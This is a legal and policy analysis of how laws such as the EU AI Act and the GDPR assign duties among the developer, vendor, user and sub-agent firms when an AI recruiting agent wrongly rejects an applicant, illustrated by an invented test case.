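# Defining the regulated party when an AI system acts across many organizations

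## What a regulated party is, and a test case

A regulated party is the person or organization that a law places duties on and that a regulator can sanction for failing to meet them. In food law it is mostly the business that makes or sells the food, and in banking law it is the bank. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have so far taken much the same approach, binding the company that sells a system, the organization that uses it, the firm that holds a licence, or whoever carries out a certain activity. It is harder to choose the regulated party when the system is an AI agent, which plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using software tools and acting in other systems. A single task may involve one company's model, another's software, a third's data and a fourth's payment service.

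Lawyers treat the choice of regulated party as one part of a law's scope. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) distinguishes what a law regulates (its material scope), whom it regulates (its personal scope), and where and when it applies. Schuett focuses on material scope and writes that personal scope "deserves a paper on its own". Personal scope is an important issue for the drafters of a law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes the whole design problem, to a first approximation, as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations.

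### Why a law needs someone to bind

A rule that hiring software must not discriminate has an effect only when a particular company has to test the software, alter it or stop using it. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that regulators can tolerate imprecise technical terms as long as an identifiable entity bears each obligation. When the boundary between a model and the system around it also determines who bears which duty, imprecise terms can assign duties to the wrong company, make two companies do the same work, or leave the work undone. The paper's example is Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro, which also covers safety filters that are part of the product rather than the model. This imprecision is harmless while one company runs both, but if different companies supplied the model and the filters, a duty to document "the model" could leave no one responsible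 for documenting the filters.

Software cannot take on the duty, though organizations have tried to hand it to their systems. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe how an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, reasoning that an organization that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on the regulatory responsibility.

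The party must also be able to do what the law demands. Regulators usually take this for granted because they assume that the party can foresee and control its own risks. The regulator must also be able to reach the party, because it can do little to enforce a duty on a company with no office, assets or representative in the country. *Recital 82*, in the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, gives enforcement as one reason why someone established in the Union must always be able to provide authorities with information on a system's compliance.

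### Duties before harm, payment after it

A regulatory duty applies before anything has gone wrong. If a law requires an employer to test its hiring software every year and the employer skips the test, a regulator can fine the employer even if no applicant was harmed. Under civil liability, an injured person has to sue and prove the harm, along with whatever fault the law requires, before the defendant must pay compensation. The regulatory duty and the civil liability can fall on different companies.

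In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell explains why a society might want both liability and regulation. He identifies four factors for choosing between them: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether a party could pay for the harm it did, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), models the first three mathematically. A party spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would cause harm h. The socially optimal x minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. If liability is the only control, victims sue with probability q, and the party has assets y, the party will instead minimize x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), because it never pays more than it owns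 and pays nothing if no one sues. With harm of €10 million, assets of €2 million and a one-in-four chance of a suit, the party takes only as much care as would be optimal for a harm of €500,000, a twentieth of the actual harm.

Regulation avoids this dilution, but the regulator in the model cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for all. The best single standard fits the average risk, which leads low-risk parties to take too much care and high-risk parties too little. Shavell finds that combining liability and regulation works best where victims sue fairly often and parties can pay a sizable share of the harm. The regulatory standard can then be lower than it would be under regulation alone, because the threat of a suit pushes the riskier parties to exceed it. Where suits are rare enough, or assets small enough, liability adds nothing to regulation.

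AI agents are probably closer to that second end. Shavell notes that victims might not sue where harm is widely dispersed or hard to trace to its source. Harm from several agents working together is very hard to trace. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites a 2025 study of failed tasks on which several agents had worked together. The best AI method identified the agent at fault in 53.5% of cases and the step at fault in 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs, and marked 15 to 30% of cases as uncertain. Today's models may well do better, but they would need the logs, which a rejected job applicant doesn't have.

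In Shavell's model, each accident has a single potential injurer, so it is always clear whom the standard binds. With an AI agent, a lawmaker must first decide whom the standard binds.

### An agent and the companies behind it

In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet describes an agent as a general-purpose model (one usable for many tasks, on which other companies build their own systems) with added scaffolding, such as access to outside tools. Reed and colleagues add that the user sets the goal, but the agent works out the means and changes them as new information comes in. They say it can also bring in other AI systems as assistants and act directly, including by starting transactions and making payments.

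Even the goal may not come from the user alone. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) allows for a goal that comes from the developer, the user or both. A retailer might ask its agent for ten warehouse workers, while the vendor's built-in instructions define a good worker.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks one round of an agent's work into steps. The user sends a request. The agent program accepts it, assesses the current situation and sends input to the language model. The model returns text and instructions for tools. The agent program approves the instructions and activates the tools, each of which runs if its own access settings allow. The program then accepts or rejects the results, reassesses the situation and possibly replies to the user. Under the paper's rule, whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. This rule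 works well for software components, but it does not settle which organization is responsible for each component. That question is particularly difficult for the agent program, because one company wrote it and another is running it.

All the organizations whose models, software, data, tools or agents take part in a task form its agent chain. The developer trains the model, and cloud companies and data suppliers are further back in the chain, as mapped in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025). A developer knows its model's general weaknesses and controls the training, but rarely knows what job the model is doing. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once the model is built into a particular agent with particular tools, but that they are better placed than anyone downstream to stop a model from reproducing sensitive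 training data.

The agent builder chooses the model, writes the standing instructions, connects the tools and sets the permissions. Reed and colleagues call such firms deployers, whereas the AI Act reserves that word for the organization using the system. They observe that these firms are often smaller and less technically capable than developers. The organization using the agent knows its own purpose best. It sets the task and decides whether an employee reviews the result, but it may not know about flaws that the developer or the builder has found. With some products, the organization using the agent also builds it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used agent products, including enterprise tools that customers use to build their own agents.

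The organization using the agent is usually also its principal, the person or organization the agent acts for. But when a staffing agency runs an agent for a client, the client is the principal.

Companies further along may have no contract with the user. The owners of the tools and websites on which the agent acts control access and the quality of their own data, but they see only the requests that reach them. While running, an agent may also call on a sub-agent to do part of the task. That sub-agent may belong to another company, which sees its own part of the job but seldom the reason for it. Shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent now make these calls between companies easy. Nugteren notes that the person at the screen sees one interface and may not know that the agent has passed queries to others.

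Older AI systems seldom involved so many organizations. A system for a single task was often built jointly by its developer and its user, and both could foresee most of the harm it might do. With general-purpose AI, according to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), the chain has more roles, the roles are more specialised, and the developer's work is much further removed from the eventual harm. One company can still hold several roles. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, coders enter the same organization twice if it both used the system and built the component.

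### The test case

The companies below are invented. The facts stay the same whichever law applies to them.

1. Retailer R needs warehouse staff. It uses a recruiting agent that vendor V sells, and has set the agent to reject unsuitable applicants without review by R's employees.
2. V built the agent on a general-purpose model from developer M.
3. While handling an application, the agent calls on a background-check agent that firm B runs. Neither R nor V had picked B beforehand.
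4. The agent pays B's fee from R's account at bank K.
5. B's agent returns a criminal record with the label "possible match", which B uses for records where the name fits but nobody has confirmed the identity. The recruiting agent treats the record as a confirmed conviction.
6. The agent rejects the applicant, who has no criminal record.

B's agent did what B designed it to do, and the recruiting agent applied its instructions on convictions. The error arose between the two agents, over what a label meant. Several companies could have made it less likely. M could have trained its model to ask about unclear labels, V could have limited which outside agents its product may call, B could have held back unconfirmed matches, and R could have had someone read the rejections. K saw a small payment to a background-check firm.

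Most of this is now ordinary business. *AI in Recruiting* (2026), from SHRM, the American association of human resources professionals, reports that about 40% of human resources departments use AI, mostly in recruitment. *Background Checks Just Became a Conversation With Candidate MCP* (Boggess, 2025) announced a service that lets customers' AI agents query the background-check company Checkr. Its first release handled matters such as a report's status and expected completion, so firm B's agent does somewhat more than that release did.

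There is also evidence that parts that work alone can fail together. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, which Nugteren cites, reports that Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% for either model alone. The study tested deliberate misuse, so the figure does not indicate how often two honest companies' agents will misread each other. The stock market's Flash Crash of 2010 is a closer precedent. Automated trading systems reacted to one sell order and then to each other, and nearly $1 trillion in market value vanished for several minutes, though no individual system had malfunctioned.

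### Five scoping designs and two tests

A scoping design is the method by which a law picks out its regulated parties. Five are in common use or under serious discussion.

- By role towards a product: the law binds companies for developing, selling or using a product, as the AI Act mainly does.
- By use: duties attach to AI that serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or lending, and fall on those who supply or use it for that purpose.
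- By licence: nobody may carry on the activity without a regulator's authorization, which is the rule for financial services under section 19 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.
- By activity: the law binds whoever does a certain thing, with or without a licence, as data protection law does with the processing of personal data.
- By size: the law binds companies above a threshold, which may measure the company, as in the $1 billion of yearly AI research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, offer as an illustration, or its model, as in the 10²⁶ training operations of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

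Actual laws combine these approaches. The AI Act sorts parties by role, reserves its fullest duties for certain products and listed uses, and sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for the largest models. Hiring is one of the listed uses, and the rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026.

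Each design approximates the definition lawmakers would really like to write, "whoever could have prevented the harm". Two tests of how well it does this are whether it leaves gaps and whether it overreaches. A design leaves a gap if harm that the law aims to prevent can occur even though no party has a duty it is able to perform. It overreaches if it binds people who cannot affect the risk, or whose burden far exceeds the risk.

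Both tests adapt two faults that Schuett looks for in any legal definition. Under-inclusive definitions leave out cases that the law should cover, and over-inclusive ones cover cases that need no regulation. The test for a gap has to be stricter for parties, because a law can name a party and still leave a gap. For example, a duty on R to confirm the accuracy of B's records would leave a gap even though it names R, because R did not know that its agent had called B.

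Overreach tends to come from broad wording. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of use-based rules, give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill on AI in decisions such as hiring. If a company large enough to be covered advertised a job on social media, the platform's algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement, so the company would plausibly have had to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan for posting it. This is the bill at its broadest, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a court might have refused to go so far, but the employer would have had to rely on the court to do so.

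Fixing one of these two faults tends to make the other worse. The quickest way to close the gap in R's case is to bind every company in the chain, but K would then have to answer for a hiring decision when it saw only the payment.

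## Provider: the company that puts the system on the market

The EU AI Act places most of its duties on the provider, roughly the company that brings an AI product to market under its own name. The idea comes from European product safety law, which holds the manufacturer of a toy or a lift responsible because it designed the product and can change the design. The provider is harder to identify when the product is an AI agent.

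### The definition in Article 3(3)

Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market under their own name or brand. Anyone who instead puts such a system into service under their own name or brand is also a provider. The definition applies whether the system or model is paid for or free.

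The provider can be a natural or legal person, a public authority, an agency or another body. "Agency" here means a government agency, so the list excludes software agents.

A company meets the development condition whether it builds the system itself or pays a contractor to build it. If V had outsourced the whole recruiting agent, V would still be the provider, and the contractor would not, because the contractor never offered the product under its own name.

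Placing a system or model on the market means supplying it for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity, for distribution or use in the Union. Because only the first supply counts, a company that resells V's agent under V's name is a distributor, and a European company that brings in an American firm's product under that firm's name is an importer. The Act uses "operator" for all these parties, including deployers, which is much broader than the word's use in most laws.

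"Putting into service" covers a system supplied directly to the deployer for first use and a system that a company builds for itself. If R had written the recruiting agent in-house, R would be its provider even though nobody else could buy it. Without this rule, a large employer could avoid the provider's duties by writing its own hiring software.

A provider's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Whether hiring software is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which is the use stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. V sells its agent for recruitment, so the agent is high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) lists the resulting requirements, which cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. V must show in a conformity assessment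 that the agent meets these requirements, and must register it in an EU database. V also makes the first judgement on whether its product is high-risk, and the authorities check that judgement afterwards.

### Why agents have no category of their own

Article 3 defines more than sixty terms, but not "AI agent". In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators left the term out on purpose and that the existing categories cover agents. The Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, so that legislators don't have to rewrite the definitions each time the technology changes.

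They argue that an agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. The definition includes systems with "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both an agent that asks permission before every action and one that never asks. It allows for systems that adapt after deployment, as an agent does when it builds up memory or adjusts to feedback. It also requires outputs that can influence "physical or virtual environments", and an agent that sends emails or makes payments does this more directly than a chatbot that only produces text.

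On this view, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine kinds, most of which share a design, a language model that calls tools. A customer service agent that looks up orders and issues refunds is subject only to transparency duties under the AI Act, unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that processes invoices becomes high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness. An agent that screens and ranks job applicants is high-risk from the start. A special category for agents would group these three together because of their design, which has little to do with the harm each can cause.

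The argument establishes that the Act regulates agents, but it is weaker on whether the Act's duties suit them, as Nannini and colleagues acknowledge. They report that by early 2026 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, had published no guidance specifically on agents. They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. They advise providers to begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. V could list the calendars and email accounts its agent uses, but it could not have listed B, which the agent found while running.

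An agent is also a system, not a model, and the Act gives each its own provider. M is the provider of the general-purpose model, and V, which the Act calls a "downstream provider", is the provider of the system built on it. M must document its model and tell companies such as V what the model can and cannot do. M has further duties if the model is in the largest class, which poses what the Act calls systemic risk. None of these duties is specific to hiring. V's duty to make the recruiting agent accurate and robust for its purpose bears most directly on the misread "possible match".

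The two companies also have different supervisors. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities would normally supervise V. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, would generally put both the model and the recruiting agent built on it under the AI Office if M sold the agent itself or belonged to the same corporate group as V. R would stay under national supervision.

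### How another company becomes the provider

The first supply normally settles who the provider is, but other companies may change the product afterwards. Under *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

1. puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service;
2. makes a substantial modification to such a system, which remains high-risk;
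3. changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

R could become the provider through rebranding alone, without changing the software, if it presented V's agent to applicants as its own "R Careers Assistant". This is the only one of the three cases in which the article expressly allows a contract to allocate the duties differently, so R could ask V to keep them.

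A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Schnurr, writing for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, applies this definition to a case much like R's. A retailer buys a system that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources (HR) department then uses it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes together probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

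Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the unchanged system for all its vacancies, retrain it regularly on the last twelve months of applications, or adjust the scoring weights and lower the shortlist cut-off through settings the vendor supplies. The vendor might also replace the underlying model with a newer one that predicts differently. Schnurr leaves all of these cases open because each can change who gets a job interview, even though it looks like ordinary maintenance.

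Much then depends on V's conformity assessment. If V assessed a range of cut-offs, R can move the cut-off and remain a deployer, but if V assessed only one, the same change might make R the provider. Schnurr describes the breadth of the assessment as a strategic choice for the vendor, since it determines who has to reassess the system later. R's decision to let the agent reject applicants without review raises the same problem. If V offers that setting and has assessed it, R has modified nothing. But if V assessed the agent assuming that a recruiter reads each rejection, R has changed how humans oversee it, which Schnurr includes among the changes that can shift a system's risk.

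Schnurr's example of a changed purpose is a company that licenses a general chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has not altered the assistant. V would be in this position if it had built on M's finished assistant. V built on M's model instead, so it made a new system and is the provider directly under Article 3(3). V has the same duties either way, but M's obligations towards V differ.

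### The one-third rule for modified models

V might also fine-tune M's model by training it further on examples of good and bad hiring decisions. Article 25 deals with systems, so the Commission covered modified models in separate guidelines in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification used more than one third of the computation used to train the original model.

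A calculation with invented figures shows how high that is. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. Suppose M's model has 200 billion parameters and M trained it on 15 trillion tokens. V fine-tunes it on 500,000 job applications of 2,000 tokens each, going through them three times, for a total of 3 billion tokens.

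- M's training: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations
- One third of that: 6 × 10²⁴ operations
- V's fine-tuning: 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10⁹) = 3.6 × 10²¹ operations

V has used 0.02% of M's computation and would need nearly 1,700 times as much to exceed the threshold. The number of parameters is the same on both sides, so the test only compares tokens, and V would have to train on more than 5 trillion.

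If V neither knows nor can estimate how much computation M used, the guidelines substitute one third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. V used 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, which is below both thresholds and about a ninth of the lower one.

A company that did cross the line would not take over all of M's duties. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, explains that the company's obligations cover only the modification, for instance adding the new data sources and methods to M's documentation. A company that modifies a model purely for internal use normally has none of a model provider's duties. Schnurr points out that this exemption requires, among other things, that the use does not affect people's rights, and a hiring model would probably fail that condition.

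Computation is a crude measure of how much a model has changed. A little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training, and a test based on the amount of computation won't detect it, though the Commission could still consider the effect because the test is only indicative. The rule does at least spare most businesses that adapt a model for one job, but it does not release V from its duties for the recruiting agent. If V fine-tunes the model after the agent is on sale, it still has to determine whether it has substantially modified its own system and needs a new conformity assessment.

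### What the first provider and the suppliers still owe

When another company becomes the provider of a system under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate closely with the new provider. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this cooperation includes, where relevant, enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation.

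The original provider can avoid all of this by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Schnurr notes that nobody has settled where such a statement must appear, or whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards. The original provider may also not know that it has a successor to help. The Act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider, and a provider that offers its assistant to thousands of customers through a programming interface can hardly monitor what each one builds.

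Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for it must make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Models were added to the list in 2026, so M clearly must have such an agreement with V. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so M would need the agreement even if its model were free and open-source.

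This rule has no opt-out. If V had built on M's finished assistant, and M had forbidden high-risk uses, M would have no duty to cooperate with V as its successor but might still owe V assistance as a supplier. Schnurr identified this conflict in June 2026, and the amended text leaves it in place. The European Union has now made a breach of either rule punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

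Written agreements suit suppliers that a provider chooses in advance. V can negotiate with M for months before selling anything, but it has no agreement with B because its agent chose B in the middle of a task. The article has no procedure for suppliers that an agent finds on its own.

### General-purpose products and linked agents

Because a system's classification depends so much on its intended purpose, a provider has a reason to describe its product vaguely. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, are meant to remove that incentive. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose and the system as high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not help a provider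 whose examples or advertising promote them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observes that many providers of general-purpose AI name HR and recruitment in their marketing, and thinks the draft may set a high bar for them.

In another of Schnurr's cases, an employer licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. The worry is reasonable, although Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in a high threshold, are among the CERRE members that supported the series or contributed to it.

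Under the draft guidelines, whether M is the provider of a high-risk system would depend largely on how M advertises the assistant. If M sells it as suitable for everything, the assistant is already high-risk and M is its provider. The employer is then only a deployer, because the rule on changed purposes applies only to systems that were not high-risk before. If M excludes hiring in all its materials, the assistant is not high-risk, and an employer whose staff use it to rank candidates risks becoming the provider. The exclusion would probably also release M from the duty to cooperate with that employer. The employer would then have to produce technical documentation for a system whose workings it has never seen, which is close to a gap in the rules.

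The draft also addresses providers who might split one high-risk system into several harmless-looking parts. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission would classify them as a single system. This expressly includes agents that interact through linked actions, as long as the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. A part is excluded only if it is genuinely separable and its outputs do not materially influence the individual case. B's agent supplied the record that led to the rejection, so B could not easily argue that its agent's role was merely preparatory.

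Classifying the combination does not identify its provider. V is the obvious candidate because its agent made the connection, but V did not design B's agent and had no chance to assess the two together. B is the provider of its own agent, which may well be high-risk on its own if B offers it for vetting job applicants. Schnurr encounters the same difficulty with four linked hospital systems from different vendors and with agents that drift into a high-risk purpose no company chose.

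V also could not avoid high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. Under the draft, human involvement does not affect whether a system's purpose is on the high-risk list. It can help show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may qualify for an exemption, but V's agent does more than that because it decides whom to reject.

Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, says that the consultation closed on 23 July 2026 after an extension and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. In the draft, the Commission also promises separate guidelines on Article 25. Its list of planned guidance,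 *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes those and another set on substantial modification. Neither set seems to have appeared yet, so R has no official answer on whether changing its settings would make it a provider.

### When the duties start

The amending regulation, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied to hiring software from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed use, such as V's agent, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 25 is in the same part of the Act, so the same dates apply to it. The rules were postponed mainly because technical standards were late and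 member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament, the standard on quality management had been published by October 2026 and the rest were still in development.

The rules for general-purpose models kept their earlier date and have applied since 2 August 2025. If the agent wrongly rejected the applicant today, M would already have its duties as a model provider. V would have none of the high-risk duties yet, and R could not yet become a provider under Article 25.

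V may keep that freedom for a while after December 2027. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with an exception for systems meant for public authorities. One lawful sale before the deadline is enough to protect later sales of the same type and model, so V could keep selling its agent to new customers without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays the same. But an agent's vendor will usually want to move to a newer AI model within months, and the Act's preamble treats a significant change of design as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. V's grace period may therefore end when it first changes the AI model, one of the changes Schnurr could not classify with certainty.

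## Deployer: the organization that uses the system

The AI Act also regulates the deployer, which Article 3(4) defines as any person or body that uses an AI system "under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. R is the deployer of V's recruiting agent because R uses it to fill jobs, even though R did not write the software and may not know how it works.

### What "under its authority" means

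The Act does not define "under its authority", and its preamble only repeats the phrase. R has authority over the agent in an ordinary sense, because it chose to use the agent, set its task and can switch it off. The location of the software can't be the test. V probably runs its agent on its own servers or a cloud company's, as most vendors of business software do. If only the company running the servers could be a deployer, hardly any customer would be one, and duties meant for employers would bind software vendors instead.

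R keeps that authority when the agent acts inside another company's systems. If the agent logs in to bank K to pay B's fee, K decides what the login permits, but K is only receiving an instruction, as it would from one of R's employees.

It is harder to say who deploys B's agent. R may use it too, through its own agent, and so be its deployer, or B alone may use it, to answer queries. The deployer's duties fit the second reading better, because a deployer has to follow the instructions for using the system, monitor it and suspend it if necessary. R had no instructions for B's agent and could not have suspended it. At most, R could have stopped its own agent from sending queries. The first reading would be more convincing if R had opened an account with B and chosen the settings.

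Bristows, a British law firm, says that an agent that delegates to sub-agents may be one AI system or several, depending on whether the sub-agents are separate products or only internal components. If V had built the background check into its own product, R would be the deployer of the whole. B offers its agent separately, so there are probably two systems, each with its own deployer. The Commission's draft guidelines might still treat the two as one system when classifying the risk. It would then be unclear whether R had "used" the combined system, since R did not know about half of it.

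### The duties in Article 26

Article 26 lists what the deployer of a high-risk system must do. R would have to:

- use the agent according to V's instructions
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
- ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as R controls those data
- monitor the agent, report serious incidents, and suspend its use and alert V and the authorities if there is reason to think it may present a risk
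- keep the automatic logs that are under R's control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace
- tell applicants that a high-risk system makes decisions about them or helps to make them
- cooperate with the authorities.

Reed and colleagues point out that most of these are duties of care. The deployer guarantees that it has a monitoring system but does not guarantee that harm will be avoided. They regard the duty to suspend a risky system as the exception, because it becomes absolute once the deployer has reason to act.

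In the test case, R controls the application form but not the criminal record that B's agent returned, so the duty on input data probably does not cover the record. The duty to keep logs does not extend to B's logs either, although they would show what "possible match" meant.

Human oversight is the duty most likely to have prevented the rejection, but Article 26 does not require anyone to read every decision. If V's instructions require a recruiter to review rejections, R broke them by turning the review off. If the instructions allow rejection without review, R might fulfill every listed duty and still reject the applicant.

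According to Bristows, overseeing an agent is difficult because it may do something irreversible before a person looks, busy staff who have to approve every step tend to do so without proper review, and nobody sees the intermediate steps when agents pass work to one another. The firm suggests letting routine actions run automatically and logging them, while holding risky ones for approval. For example, R could let the agent reject applicants who lack a required licence, but have a recruiter review any rejection based on a criminal record before it takes effect.

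These duties start in December 2027, with the other rules for high-risk uses. The grace period for systems already on the market covers deployers as well as providers, so R may have no Article 26 duties while V's design stays the same.

### Provider and deployer at once

According to the Act's preamble, a company may act in more than one role and must then perform the duties of each. R would be both provider and deployer if it wrote the recruiting agent itself and used it to hire, or if it bought a system and became its provider by changing the system's purpose. B is probably both too, since it built its agent and runs it to answer other companies' queries.

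Combining the roles removes a safeguard. When V and R are separate, V has to write instructions that R can follow, and R has to tell V when something goes wrong, so each has some chance of noticing the other's mistakes. A company that builds its own hiring agent writes the instructions for itself and reports problems to itself, so only the regulator can check its work from outside.

### Controllers and processors

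R already has duties under data protection law, whatever happens to the AI Act's timetable. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK has kept its definitions. The GDPR's main regulated party is the controller, which, alone or with others, "determines the purposes and means" of processing personal data, meaning why and how the data is used. Organizations that decide this together are joint controllers. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf.

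R is a deployer because it uses the system. It is also a controller, the party that makes decisions about data, because it decided to screen applicants and to do it with V's agent. V is R's processor if it only runs the agent for R, and M is a further processor if the applications pass through its model. V needs R's written authorization, general or specific, before it brings in another processor. V becomes a controller itself if it starts using the applications for its own purposes, such as training its next product.

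The controller is responsible for complying with the GDPR's principles, including accuracy, and must be able to demonstrate that it has done so. The accuracy duty also covers data that R did not supply itself. R therefore has a duty under the GDPR regarding the nonexistent conviction that its agent recorded, an error that Article 26 of the AI Act probably does not cover.

### Why choosing an autonomous system is itself a decision

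An agent complicates the definition because it chooses some of the means itself. Nobody at R decided to send B the applicant's name. Reed and colleagues argue that deciding to use such a system is itself a decision about purposes and means, so the agent's later choices are part of the controller's own processing. They find the same view in data protection authorities' decisions, including those on the Dutch tax authority and Clearview AI.

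*Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), a decision by the Dutch authority Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million over how the nationality of childcare benefit applicants was processed. One violation involved a self-learning algorithm that scored applications on dozens of indicators, which from March 2016 to October 2018 included whether the applicant was Dutch. Each month the 100 highest-scoring applications went to an employee for a manual check. The authority found the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory. It treated the minister as the controller, although the benefits office ran the model and the algorithm selected the cases.

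The decision gives weaker support on autonomy than the account by Reed and colleagues suggests. They cite a document other than the decision for the tax authority's defence that no human had decided to discriminate. In the proceedings over the fine, the minister accepted the findings and called them very serious. People had also chosen nationality as an indicator, and people checked the applications that the model selected. The decision confirms that an organization is still the controller when a learning algorithm does the selecting, but the case did not involve software that chose its own data sources.

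Clearview's software collected more than three billion facial images from the internet and indexed them. According to Reed and colleagues, the French, British, Italian and Greek authorities held that the company, not the algorithm, was responsible for this. This case is closer to that of an agent, because the software gathered the images without anyone approving each one. But Clearview had built the system for its own business, so there was no vendor to share the blame. R, by contrast, bought its agent from V, which designed how the agent looks for outside services.

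The argument still applies to R, because R could have declined to buy a product that finds its own suppliers, or could have restricted it. Taken literally, though, the argument would make buying an agent a decision about everything the agent later does. Enforcement is milder than that reading implies. Reed and colleagues observe that regulators publish guidance and are often more lenient with organizations that follow it, and that severe penalties are hard to justify for an isolated failure in a well-run system. In their view, the duty becomes something like due diligence, which is stricter than reasonable care but less than a guarantee.

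### Whether R and B are joint controllers

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says the new risks of agents include difficulty telling controllers from processors along the supply chain. Its January 2026 report on agents is early thinking and, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes, expressly not guidance. The law firm Burges Salmon attributes the difficulty to the many tools and programming interfaces that an agent uses, which create layers of processing.

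B decides which criminal records to hold, how to match names and when to apply the label "possible match", which makes it the controller of its own database and unlikely to be R's processor. R is the controller of the hiring decision. They could be joint controllers only for the exchange in which R's agent sent the applicant's details and B's agent returned a record.

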